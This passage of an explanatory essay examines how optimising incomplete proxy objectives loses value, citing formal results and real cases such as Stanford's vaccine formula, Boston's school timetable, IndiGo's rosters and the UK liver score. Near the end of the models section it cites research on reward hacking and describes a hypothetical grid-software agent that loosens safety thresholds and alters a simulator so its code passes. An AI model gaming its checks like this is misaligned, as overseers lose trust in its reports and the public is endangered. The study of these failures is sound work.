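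| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The designer is better off than at the start for most of the optimisation. The loss comes with the last 1% of the proxy score, when the optimiser removes the last units of diversity and well-being for almost no increase in the proxy. A system that started at 1, 1, 3 and 3, with a total of 8, would gain even if the same process ran to the end.

The example fits the model's assumptions only while no attribute is negative. The constraint squares each attribute, so lowering diversity from 0 to −3 would use up resource instead of freeing it. Even with a much lower floor, the optimiser would stop at zero and the total would stay at 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute the losses in this example to their second theorem, but the constraint as written cannot produce the unlimited losses that the theorem describes.

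### When losses have no limit

A constraint that does rise everywhere appears in a later discussion of the model by the philosopher Sven Neth. In Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, there are two attributes, x and y, with a true value of x + y, a proxy equal to x, and the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. The result of maximising the proxy depends on the floor of y:

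| Floor of y | Final x | Final true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Lowering the floor from 0 to −10 lets the optimiser gain another 0.07 of x by giving up 10 units of y. Lowering the floor further would make the result worse without limit.

Theorem 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identifies when this happens. The condition concerns the set of states that, ignoring the floors, satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have a true value of at least u. This set must be compact for every u, which here means that it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that either violates C(s) ≤ 0 or is worth less than u.

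If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy, omitted attribute k and level u, there is a threshold B such that the true value ends at or below u whenever the floor for k is below B. If the condition fails, this guarantee does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

The first half has a short proof. Because the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, one of those states has the highest proxy score in the set. If the floor of k is low enough, the exchange from Theorem 1 is possible at that state, so lowering k a little and raising an included attribute increases the proxy score. The highest feasible proxy score is therefore greater than the score of any state worth at least u. As the optimiser approaches that highest score, it must eventually reach only states worth less than u. This holds for every optimisation method because the argument depends only on where the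 process ends.

The condition does not always hold. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, the true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Lowering x by one unit makes room for one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so the principal gains from every exchange, however low x goes. If the proxy had been x, the principal would have lost one unit of value in every exchange. With a single linear budget and a linear true value, compactness always fails, and whether an omission does harm depends on what the proxy leaves out.

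Proposition 1 gives a more practical test, based on diminishing returns. Define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is the value the principal gets from spending one more unit of resource on attribute i. Compactness holds if three conditions are met: each sensitivity never rises as its attribute grows, and tends to zero; U and C are sums of separate terms, one for each attribute; and every ∂C/∂sᵢ stays above some fixed positive number. Under these conditions, shifting resources towards one attribute eventually means taking them from uses with a high sensitivity and spending them where the sensitivity is low. Every further unit then loses at least a fixed amount, and the third condition keeps the units coming as the neglected attribute falls.

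The two clinics that share 100 nurses show the same pattern on a small scale. Their combined benefit was 10√x + 9√y, and the best split, 55 and 45, gives 134.5. Suppose the health department's proxy includes only the first clinic. The solver then sends all 100 nurses there, and the combined benefit falls to 100. Moving the last nurse adds only 0.5 at the first clinic and removes 9 at the second. Diminishing returns lead an optimiser to spread resources among the recipients in its objective, but they also increase the harm to a recipient left out, because the last units it loses are the ones that benefit it most.

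### Floors and balance

One of Neth's two objections to the compactness condition is that it does not establish harm in any particular case, because a floor can prevent it. In the example with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and a floor of zero, a principal who starts at x = 2 and y = 2 has a true value of 4 and ends with 4.25, so optimising the proxy helps even though the condition holds. If the principal starts at x = 3 and y = 3, the true value falls from 6 to 4.25.

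His other objection is that compactness rules out any true value that has a lower limit. If no state can be worse than some level u, then the set of feasible states worth at least u includes every feasible state, so it is unbounded and therefore not compact. But a proxy can do harm even when the true value has a lower limit. Suppose we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all the states the same way. Maximising x still moves a principal from x = 3 and y = 3 to the same worse state, although compactness no longer holds.

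Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that every best feasible state has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. If it holds, then by Theorem 1 optimising the proxy cannot lead to a best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the current one. If it holds, fully optimising the proxy leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing.

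Actual Balance nearly assumes what it is meant to prove, but the principal can check it. This requires comparing the present arrangement with the best one possible without the omitted attribute, not assigning a value to every state in between. The condition is also stricter than necessary. In the recommender example, the start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 has a true value of 16. With diversity at zero and the other three attributes free to adjust, the true value can reach 17.3, so Actual Balance fails. Optimizing the proxy still does harm, because it drives well-being to zero as well.

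These results describe the outcome of full optimisation, not how quickly it is reached, and a proxy may serve the principal well for a long time before then.

### Objectives that include everything

Neth calls an objective that leaves out some attributes a subset proxy, and lists two other kinds of flawed proxy. One includes every attribute but combines them too simply, for example by adding them up without the right weights. The other tracks something the principal doesn't value but believes to be correlated with what matters. Neth regards the focus on subset proxies as a limitation of the model, though he thinks they are worth studying because some things are so hard to measure. Theorem 1 also covers the correlated kind, since its proof doesn't require the principal to value the attributes in the proxy.

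*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute the principal values. Such a "tradeoff proxy" rises with each of these attributes and can differ from the true value only in how it trades one against another. The paper considers bounded feasible sets and their Pareto frontier, the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. It proves that some tradeoff proxy is certain to bring the true value down to a level η or below, as optimisation becomes ever more powerful, if and only if some state on the frontier has a true value of η or less.

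One example is an agent that runs a restaurant's kitchen. It buys ingredients within a budget and prepares meals, and its objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, with accurate data on each. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. At one extreme of this tradeoff, the agent serves as many meals as possible and customers aren't satisfied at all. An objective can reward both attributes and still be maximized at that extreme, so including both doesn't guarantee the owner a compromise.

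When the feasible set is bounded, a proxy that omits attributes leads to a state on the Pareto frontier. The two theorems therefore imply that for any bad state reached by omitting attributes, some proxy that includes them all leads to a state just as bad. Adding the missing attributes to an objective rules out these states only if the weights are also roughly right.

How close the proxy's weights must be to the true ones depends on the shape of the feasible set. In the recommender, if revenue and engagement count ten times as much as diversity and well-being, the true value is 15.5, hardly better than the 14.1 from leaving diversity and well-being out. If they count only twice as much, the true value is 19.0 out of a possible 20. Errors in the weights can lose more value under a linear budget. If the constraint is a + b ≤ 10, with neither amount negative, and the true value is 2a + b, then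 maximizing a proxy of a + 2b puts everything into b. This gives a true value of 10 instead of 20, the worst result on the frontier.

Cross and colleagues also show that a proxy can agree with the principal about almost every option and still lead to the worst outcome. In their example, two trains approach a junction where an agent controls two switches with four possible settings. The operators value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. An agent that agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1.0 will choose the crash, even though it is wrong about only one setting. Similarly, Dantzig's dry-weight formula probably ranked ordinary menus quite sensibly, but the solver chose the vinegar because the formula scored it highest.

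These proofs show that bad proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say they do not show that such proxies are likely, which would require an assumption about how proxies arise. A restaurant owner who chose the weights with any care would probably not choose an objective that sacrifices every customer's satisfaction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result is stronger in this respect, because under their conditions every proxy that omits part of the true objective fails.

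### How much information a safe objective needs

A principal who cannot list every attribute might still hope to give the optimiser enough guidance to avoid disaster. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculated a minimum for the amount of guidance needed. In their model, a designer gives an agent a proxy that scores outcomes. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses whatever behaviour maximises the expected proxy score. They measure guidance as the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the true scores.

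A catastrophe is defined by two baselines. The higher one is the value of acting with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot with random settings falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The lower one is the value of competently pursuing an objective that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. A result counts as catastrophic if its expected true value is below a threshold T that lies between the two. To reach T, the proxy must contain at least

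(1/p) × [T log₂(T/v) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − v))] bits

Here v is the average true score from pursuing an unrelated objective, plus half a standard deviation. p is the chance, averaged over the possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried.

The expression in square brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer and harder to pick out. The factor 1/p arises because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to point to enough of them that the agent has others to try. If each outcome is attainable one time in a million, the proxy has to point to about a million safe outcomes.

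With T at 0.5, v at 0.01 and p at one in a million, the minimum is only about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive amounts by considering an agent that maintains a company's software, where one outcome is a whole history of future requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. Halving v adds only about half a bit when T is 0.5, so v must be extremely small for the bracketed expression to be that large.

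The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. One is that the true scores of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about an almost identical one. Another is that the scores are independent of what the agent can attain. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups with the same score. They argue that the requirement remains huge, but this argument assumes that all the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments. A rule such as "use at least two suppliers" takes very few bits to state, yet it covers an enormous number of orders, at least one of which is nearly always possible.

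A related model leads to a milder conclusion. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, also assume that the true scores of different responses are independent. In their model, the designer supplies M comparisons between pairs of responses, and a budget K limits how far the optimised system may depart from its original behaviour. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), so going from a thousand comparisons to a million still increases the gain, but only by about 40%. In tests on language models, with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large model in place of human judges, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

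In the model of Aouad and colleagues, a choice based on an uninformative objective is no worse on average than the original behaviour, whereas Marklund and colleagues assume that it is far worse. This assumption determines whether a poorly informed optimiser is merely useless or dangerous, and the answer probably varies with what the optimiser controls. Even in the model of Marklund and colleagues, some proxy with very little information can improve on the starting point if the agent's capability is limited enough.

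### What a real allocation system has in common with the models

A purchasing program almost perfectly meets one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions, that optimisation runs to the end. Its linear solver returns the final allocation at once, so nobody sees a good middle stage like the one in the recommender's table.

The assumption that giving up any attribute frees some resource is less secure. In Stigler's cheapest diet, protein came with the cheap beans, so reducing it would have made the diet more expensive. Attributes often come in bundles like this, and an omitted attribute is at risk only if having less of it improves the score. Evenness in the grain order is at risk because any increase in it costs money.

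Unlimited losses do not arise in ordinary allocation, because budgets are finite and nobody can order fewer than zero tonnes or assign fewer than zero nurses. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) analyse a case of this kind, in which an agent divides limited effort among several qualities. None of the qualities can be negative, and effort on each has diminishing returns. An evaluation measures only some of them. The agent gives weight λ, between 0 and 1, to the evaluation and the remaining weight to the principal's own aims. Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured qualities never get more effort than in the best allocation, and usually get less, and that the overall result is worse than the best one.

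This is a shortfall from the best allocation, and it can be small. Suppose an agent assigns the 100 nurses, the evaluation weights the first clinic correctly and omits the second, and λ is one half. The agent sends 83 nurses to the first clinic and 17 to the second, for a benefit of 128, which is 5% below the best. Many starting allocations would be worse. An agent that already shares some of the principal's aims, as a language model may, therefore does less damage with an incomplete objective than a solver that follows only that objective.

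For a grain buyer who now splits the order equally between A and B, Neth's Actual Balance depends on the $100 threshold for preferring that split to A alone. If the first 500 tonnes are worth more than that extra $100 per tonne, the buyer would be worse off ordering everything from any single supplier, because A is the cheapest. Below the threshold, moving to A is an improvement, even though the objective ignored evenness.

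The information result's assumptions fit this purchase badly. The buyer knows which orders are possible, and similar orders have similar consequences, so a short rule can exclude most of the bad ones. An agent with wider powers is harder to cover with rules. Wang and Huang assume that each new tool, and each pair of tools that interact, adds something to check. If all the pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 55 things to check and 20 tools create at least 210, so a team that doubles its checks when it doubles its tools covers a smaller share of what needs checking.

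Giving a system wider powers also weakens the limits on how much harm it can do. The grain solver can only set four quantities and cannot push anything below zero. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software, with an objective based on the number of outages and on passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the count, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The thresholds had limited how badly the grid could fail, but they were part of the code that the agent was allowed to change.

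## Omissions in deployed allocation systems and how they came to light

Omissions in deployed allocation systems tend to become public when the people who lost out can see that they did. Hospital staff compare vaccination appointments, parents read a new school timetable, and reporters write about their complaints. The entry on Stanford's vaccine formula in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, is based on news stories of this kind. Known cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they leave out systems that worked, omissions that staff fixed before launch, and omissions that nobody noticed.

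Cases from deployed systems rarely involve an omission alone. People can also reject an allocation because the data are wrong, the target was badly chosen, or they disagree over a known trade-off, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

### Stanford's vaccine queue

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a formula to rank its staff for a first round of 5,000 Pfizer vaccine doses. Each person got a score between 0 and 3.48, and those with the highest scores came first (The Stanford Daily, *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*, 2020). The score was the sum of points for age, job and state public health guidelines. People aged 65 and over or 25 and under got age points, and job points depended on COVID-19 prevalence and test figures for each job and department (Government Technology, *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline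 Workers at Back of Line*).

Stanford's list for its first 5,000 vaccines included only seven of its about 1,300 residents (doctors in training). The hospital had asked residents to volunteer for intensive care that same week, as reported in ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020). Some senior doctors who had been working from home by video were ahead of the residents.

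Stanford's hospital wanted to protect staff who were treating infected patients, but its vaccine formula apparently didn't measure which staff were treating them. *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) gives the example of a 68-year-old clinician who normally works on the wards but now sees patients remotely. This clinician's age and job would put them near the front of the queue, even though their risk of infection at work had almost disappeared. Residents, by contrast, ranked too low for their risk. Most American doctors are over 25 when they finish medical school, so residents were too old for one set of age points and too young for the other.

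Bad data made things worse. A chief resident told colleagues by email that they had no assigned "location" to enter into the calculation, a gap that a more complete staff file would have fixed. The target was also questionable. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies medical algorithms, thought the formula gave too much weight to the risk of becoming seriously ill and too little to the risk of infection. A hospital has good reason to favour older people if it mainly wants to prevent staff deaths, but not if it mainly wants to prevent infections.

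Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, wrote that most residents would have received one of the first 10,000 doses. The leadership had not realised that almost none would receive one of the first 5,000. A ranking can look reasonable overall and still give an unacceptable result at the point where supplies run out.

The residents' council wrote that hospital leaders had known about the error on Tuesday, three days before vaccinations began. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, declined to comment on this but said people had mistaken draft lists for final ones. That Friday, residents protested, and a manager told them the algorithm clearly hadn't worked, according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020). Obermeyer objected to officials blaming a formula they had designed themselves. The formula consisted of rules written by people, although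 the AI Incident Database lists its technique as machine learning.

Stanford dropped the formula and asked department heads to name the people at highest risk. By Monday night it had vaccinated more than 600 residents and fellows. The method that replaced the formula still considers age and health but gives more weight to where people work. Intensive care, emergency and COVID-19 units are in the top group.

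Sehgal argued in defence that other hospitals used similar variables and that any choice of weights puts someone further back. That is a fair point about choosing between protecting older staff and exposed staff, but Leonard's account suggests that nobody at Stanford had made that choice knowingly. The University of California, San Francisco, put everyone who worked in its riskiest areas, including cleaners, into one priority group. Just over half of the first 896 people it vaccinated were nurses and residents.

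### Boston's school start times

Boston's school officials knew much more about the likely effects of their plan. The district staggers the start of the school day so that one bus can serve up to three schools each morning, and most of its start times dated from 1990. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe the optimiser they built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to choose new times for all 125 schools. In simplified form, it solves

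minimise Σ aₛ(tₛ) + Σ bₛᵣ(tₛ, tᵣ)

where tₛ is the start time of school s. The first sum penalises times that are bad for a school. The second runs over pairs of schools and penalises times that make it hard for them to share buses. After consulting the public, the district chose four aims: later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools, good times for schools with many special education students, and savings on transport. Each school had to have exactly one start time from a permitted list, and large neighbouring high schools could not finish at the same moment, because crowds at nearby transit stops might be unsafe.

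The timetable did very well on these measures. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 fell from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 fell from 33% to 15%. The district expected to have up to $18 million more for classrooms. In December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved the policy behind the timetable.

But the timetable would also have changed the start time of 84% of schools. *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that 17 elementary schools would have moved by two hours or more. Some would have gone from 9:30 to 7:15. An online petition against the plan gathered nearly 9,000 signatures, and nine days after the vote the superintendent announced that the district would rethink it. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, said no school's start time should change by more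 than an hour from one year to the next. The district eventually abandoned the new times.

The timetable did not include Wu's limit, but the model could have. Bertsimas and colleagues list a penalty for departing from current start times among the options they explored with the district, though it evidently had little or no weight in the chosen timetable. A one-hour limit would still have allowed the main health benefit, since a high school starting at 7:30 could have moved to 8:30. It would probably have required more buses or left more young children finishing late, and the optimiser could have estimated these effects before the vote.

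The dispute was still mostly a political one over a trade-off. Officials had said openly that some schools would have to shift by two hours or more. The old start times also favoured richer neighbourhoods, where elementary schools started later. Under the new plan, about 54% of students in each major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. The MIT team noticed that most critics came from wealthier parts of the city.

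Civil rights groups also opposed the plan, pointing out that parents in low-wage jobs often can't rearrange their work around a school day that ends at 1:15 or pay for care afterwards. The district's equity analysis covered who got which start times but omitted how easily each family could adapt to them.

About 10,000 people had taken part in the consultation, which included 17 public meetings, but it had not made clear how much individual timetables would change. Many people who liked the aims disliked the result for their own school. Bertsimas and colleagues defend the model by saying that no set of times could satisfy everyone and that the families' concerns can be added as further objectives. The Regulatory Review notes that giving more weight to stability would have meant less equity.

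The district kept the same team's bus routes. The team's program had found a way to serve the existing timetable with 530 buses instead of 650, but the district removed only 50 in the first year. This saved about $5 million, and the average ride remained about 23 minutes.

### IndiGo's pilot rosters

Boston's families saw the new timetable about nine months before it was due to start, but passengers of IndiGo, India's largest airline, had no such warning. India tightened its limits on pilots' duty hours in two phases, in July and November 2025. The government told Parliament that IndiGo had promised to comply fully and had confirmed that it was ready for its winter schedule. Between 3 and 5 December, the airline cancelled more than 2,500 flights and delayed over 1,800. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that over 300,000 passengers were affected.

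The regulator's inquiry into IndiGo's flight disruptions blamed "over-optimisation of operations" among other causes. It found that managers had focused on maximising the use of crew, aircraft and the route network, News On AIR (2026) reported. According to Business Today's *IndiGo flight disruptions* (2026), the rosters maximised duty periods and left minimal margins for recovery. The rosters were constrained by duty limits but lacked a requirement for enough spare crew to cope with disruptions.

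Suppose an airline needs 100 crews each day and each crew has an independent 3% chance of being unavailable. If it rosters exactly 100, every flight has a crew on only about 5% of days. If it rosters 105, that rises to about 90%. A planner who counts only flights per crew sees the five reserves as waste. In a real network, the shortage also spreads to later flights, because a crew that arrives late may run out of legal duty hours before its next flight.

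The airline also admitted underestimating how many crew it would need under the second phase of the rules, according to News On AIR's *DGCA Reviews IndiGo After Major Flight Disruptions* (2025). A better estimate would have reduced the shortage without creating a reserve. The inquiry criticized rosters, software support and management together, so its findings don't establish whether the planning software lacked a reserve requirement or managers set one too low.

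IndiGo attributed the disruption to the transition to the new rules, problems in crew planning and winter operating conditions. But Wolters Kluwer's *When Competition Failed Its Stress Test* points out that IndiGo's rival SpiceJet went through the same transition without a comparable collapse and ran 100 extra flights for stranded passengers. The comparison is loose, since SpiceJet clearly had spare capacity if it could add 100 flights at short notice, but it is still relevant because IndiGo's rosters lacked that capacity.

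The government ordered IndiGo to cut its planned flights by 10% to match its available pilots, according to The Week's *DGCA to deploy staff inside IndiGo HQ amid tightening oversight of airline* (2025). It also told the airline to add reserve crew. In January 2026 the regulator fined IndiGo 222 million rupees, or about $2.5 million. Deccan Herald's *IndiGo fined Rs 22.2 crore by DGCA for mass flight disruptions* lists inadequate roster buffers among the six failings. The regulator thus treated a reserve as an existing obligation, whether or not the airline's planning model included one.

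### The UK liver score

A patient waiting for a liver can't easily tell whether a formula is the reason for the wait. In 2018 the UK's organ transplant service began offering livers from many deceased donors according to a Transplant Benefit Score. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, explain that livers had previously gone to transplant centres by geographic zone, and within each centre by estimated need. The score combines two statistical models, one of survival on the waiting list and one of survival after a transplant. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

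The models look five years ahead:

score = expected years alive out of the next five with this liver − expected years alive out of the next five without it

The objective doesn't count survival beyond five years. Suppose two patients, aged 30 and 62, would each live for one year without a transplant. With one, the younger patient would live for another 40 years and the older for another 15, but both score 5 − 1 = 4. If the younger patient could survive for two years without a transplant, that patient's score would fall to 3 and the older patient would come first, although the transplant would add 38 years to the younger patient's life and 14 to the older patient's.

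Five years after the launch, clinicians raised a different concern in a letter to *The Lancet*. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) questioned the score's results and called for more transparency. If a survival model's predictions are wrong, a longer time horizon would not correct them.

The BBC later reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60, a figure TechInformed repeated. The score still determined priorities at the time. Age Discrimination Info's *Algorithmic bias* notes that younger patients also waited longer before 2018, so the score does not account for the whole gap. Waiting time is also an imperfect measure of harm, since a healthier patient can wait longer at less risk.

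The score has a substantial defence. After its introduction, more livers went to older patients, death rates became more equal across age groups and, as intended, fewer people died in the short term while waiting. Forecasts of survival decades ahead would also be much less reliable than five-year forecasts. The five-year limit is therefore best classed as a contested choice of target that leaves out survival beyond five years. That omission is serious if a transplant service should maximise total years of life, but it may not matter to someone who gives priority to those closest to death.

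### Dairy cattle and the relatedness limit

The slowest of these failures took decades to develop. Dairy breeders choose bulls by estimated genetic merit, which combines traits such as milk yield and health. If xᵢ is animal i's share of the parentage of the next generation and gᵢ is its merit, the simplest breeding problem is to maximise Σ gᵢxᵢ with the shares adding up to 1. This has the same form as the grain purchase, so the solution is to use only the top animal. Biology limits how many calves a cow can have, but with artificial insemination one bull can father tens of thousands.

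Each farmer gains by choosing the best bull, but when many farmers choose the same few bulls, the whole breed loses genetic diversity. Calves of related parents are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. Geneticists measure the loss of diversity with the effective population size, N, the size of an idealised, randomly breeding population that would lose diversity at the same rate. Inbreeding rises by about 1/(2N) per generation. Holstein-Friesians, the main black-and-white dairy breed, number in the millions, but Dairy Global's *Is there genetic diversity left in Dutch HF cows?* (2018) gives an effective size of 49 to 115 and attributes this to the use of a limited number of elite sires. Those figures imply that inbreeding rises by between 0.4 and 1.0 percentage points per generation.

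German records of 244,427 registered Holstein cows also show inbreeding rising, by 0.19 percentage points a year, which corresponds to an effective population size of only 52. Average inbreeding was below 2% among cows born between 1996 and 1999 but 3.7% among the mothers of future breeding bulls born in 1999, so the animals selected to produce the next generation were more inbred than the ordinary herd.

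Optimal contribution selection adds the missing constraint. It still maximises Σ gᵢxᵢ, but subject to

½ ΣΣ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ ≤ K

where aᵢⱼ measures how closely animals i and j are related and K is the limit. For animals that are not inbred, a is 1 for an animal with itself, ½ for full brothers and 0 for unrelated animals. If none of the animals are related, the left side is half the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, so the rule is then simply a cap on concentration.

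The rule is stricter when the selected animals are related. Suppose three bulls have merits of 10, 9 and 8, and the first two are full brothers, while the third is unrelated to them. Leaving the cows aside, an even split between the brothers has an average merit of 9.5, and an even split between the first and third bulls has 9. Both splits have a concentration index of 0.5, but the left side of the constraint is 0.375 for the brothers and 0.25 for the unrelated pair, so a limit of 0.3 rules out the brothers. Using the unrelated pair lowers average merit by half a point but makes the next generation less closely related.

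The Dutch-Flemish breeding programme adopted this method around 2000. It changed its breeding goals at about the same time, so comparing diversity before and after can't isolate the constraint's effect. Around 2010 the programme also introduced genomic selection, which estimates a young bull's merit from its DNA instead of waiting for his daughters to produce milk, and inbreeding and relatedness began to rise faster. Shorter generations can weaken the constraint even if no one changes it. If K allows inbreeding to rise by half a percentage point per generation, halving the generation length doubles the rise allowed each year.

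Breeding companies argue that genetic progress and diversity are compatible. VikingGenetics' *Nordic Holstein population with lower inbreeding* reports that inbreeding in the Nordic countries grew no faster after genomic selection arrived, while it accelerated in Italy, the United States and Canada. The company sells bull semen, so it has an interest in the claim. But in a ten-generation simulation of French Montbéliarde cattle, optimal contribution selection was also an acceptable compromise between genetic gain and diversity. Geneticists had long understood the danger of inbreeding, but the selection objective omitted it.

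### Warning signs and checks before launch

| Case | Main fault | Warning sign | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Actual exposure left out; location data missing | 7 of about 1,300 residents above the cut-off | Residents, within days |
| Boston | Disputed trade-off; little or no weight on stability | 17 elementary schools moved by two hours or more | Families, within days |
| IndiGo | Too little reserve; crew needs underestimated | Minimal recovery margins as duty limits tightened | Mass cancellations, about a month after the rule change |
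| UK livers | Disputed target; years after the fifth left out | Older patients favoured over younger ones | Clinicians and the BBC, after about five years |
| Dairy cattle | Known requirement left out of the objective | A few sires fathering much of the breed | Geneticists, over decades |

None of these signs would have shown up in the score the system was maximising. Some were visible to people who worked with the system or lived with its results, but their objections help only if somebody can act on them. In Australia, human assessors can't override the classification made by the Integrated Assessment Tool, which has determined how much government-funded home care an older person gets since 1 November 2025. The Australian Department of Health's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) explains that officials still issue the decisions but must follow the method the rules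 prescribe. A Senate committee heard that the government had decided to remove the override before the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, told HelloCare (2026) that the result betrayed the group's intentions. The minister defended the algorithm by saying that it does not replace assessors. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports that requests for review rose nearly sixfold and that the government has added a way to escalate cases, though not a full override. The increase in requests does not prove that the classifications are worse, since the rules and the programme changed at the same time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman is investigating (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged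 care assessments*, 2026).

At Stanford, running the formula on the real staff list and counting the first 5,000 doses by job would have exposed the gap. A count of the first 10,000 would not have shown it. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, suggested a simpler check: email staff a form asking for their job, age and level of training, and see who ranked highest. If the residents' council was right that the problem was known on Tuesday, before the launch, the hospital also needed somebody with the authority to delay it.

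Boston officials already knew how much each school's start time would change, but not how strongly families would object. They could have found out by showing families a draft timetable for their own school before the vote. The district could then have compared versions with different limits on those changes, though some families would have opposed all of them.

IndiGo could have tested its planned November roster by simulating a week of fog and sick leave under the new duty limits. Power grid operators similarly check that the system can survive the loss of any single component. Checking that the roster was legal on a normal day would not have revealed the missing reserve, because the reserve is needed only when something goes wrong.

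The liver score's designers had already simulated allocations using past patients. Breaking those results down by age, and comparing pairs of patients who differed only in age, would have shown who stood to gain or lose. Extending the horizon from five years to ten would have shown how much the ranking depended on that choice. These checks would have made the people responsible aware, before the score took effect, that they were choosing which patients came first, though the checks could not have settled which patients should.

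One generation of heavy selection does little visible damage, so dairy breeders needed a test that covered more generations. If they had projected the pedigree ten generations ahead under the planned use of bulls, they would have seen relatedness build up. They would have needed to repeat the projection when genomic selection shortened the time between generations.

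## Asking people for the requirements they have not stated

In several of these cases, somebody knew about the missing requirement before the system went live. Stanford's residents knew who was treating infected patients, and Boston's parents knew when they had to be at work. Asking such people takes little effort compared with recovering from a failed launch. But few people can fully answer an open question such as "what are your requirements?", because they don't think of the obvious rules and are reluctant to raise the awkward ones. Asking more people narrower questions works better, and AI agents can now ask some of those questions.

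### A procedure

1. List the people who decide on the allocation, those who receive it, those who bear the loss if it goes wrong and those who operate the system. For the grain purchase, these might be the purchasing manager, the mill, the bakeries that depend on its flour and the warehouse crew. People who bear losses often work outside the organisation, so a staff list will not include them.
2. Collect the laws, contracts and unwritten rules that apply. Start with the documents, then ask operators what a newcomer usually gets wrong in the first month. That question can bring out conventions like those of the Canadian log-truck planners.
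3. Ask for past plans that somebody rejected or changed by hand, and for the reason, which the changed plan alone may not reveal.
4. Run a premortem, a meeting in which people suppose that the plan has failed and explain how.
5. Mark each requirement as hard or soft. People say "must" loosely, so ask what would happen if the plan broke the rule, and how large a saving would justify that. If no saving would, the constraint is hard. If someone names a sum, that is a first estimate of the penalty for a soft one.
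6. Record what remains unresolved: the open question, who might answer it, what the model assumes in the meantime and what happens if that is wrong. The person approving the system can then see an assumption that would otherwise have been silent.

A checklist helps with the interviews. Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, have an AI agent look for gaps in six categories, which a human interviewer could use as well. Applied to the grain purchase, they suggest questions like these:

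| Category | Question for the buyer | What the answer could change |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and trade-offs | Does anything matter besides the bill? | A cost for shortages in the objective |
| Scope of the decision | Can part of the order wait until next month? | Extra decision variables |
| Operational constraints | How much can the warehouse unload in a day? | A limit on daily deliveries |
| Time boundaries | When does the mill run out? | A deadline |
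| Relationships | Do any suppliers depend on the same port or road? | A shared risk of failure |
| Hard or soft rules | Is 900 tonnes useless, or only inconvenient? | A constraint or a penalty |

The question about relationships is worth asking in this example because A and B ship through the same port, which closes 4% of the time, and neither can deliver when it is closed. The shared port raises the chance that an equal split between them delivers nothing from 0.25% to 4.24% (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0025). Splitting the order between A and C costs $2,500 more but lowers that chance to 0.44%. A buyer who had asked only for an equal split between two suppliers would have got A and B, the cheapest pair.

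### Premortems

The psychologist Gary Klein described the premortem for managers in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). In one of his examples, nobody had mentioned a time constraint during a research project's 90-minute kickoff meeting. During the premortem, a senior executive suggested that the project had failed because the team had too little time to prepare a business case before an upcoming corporate review. The project manager then changed the plan to fit the review.

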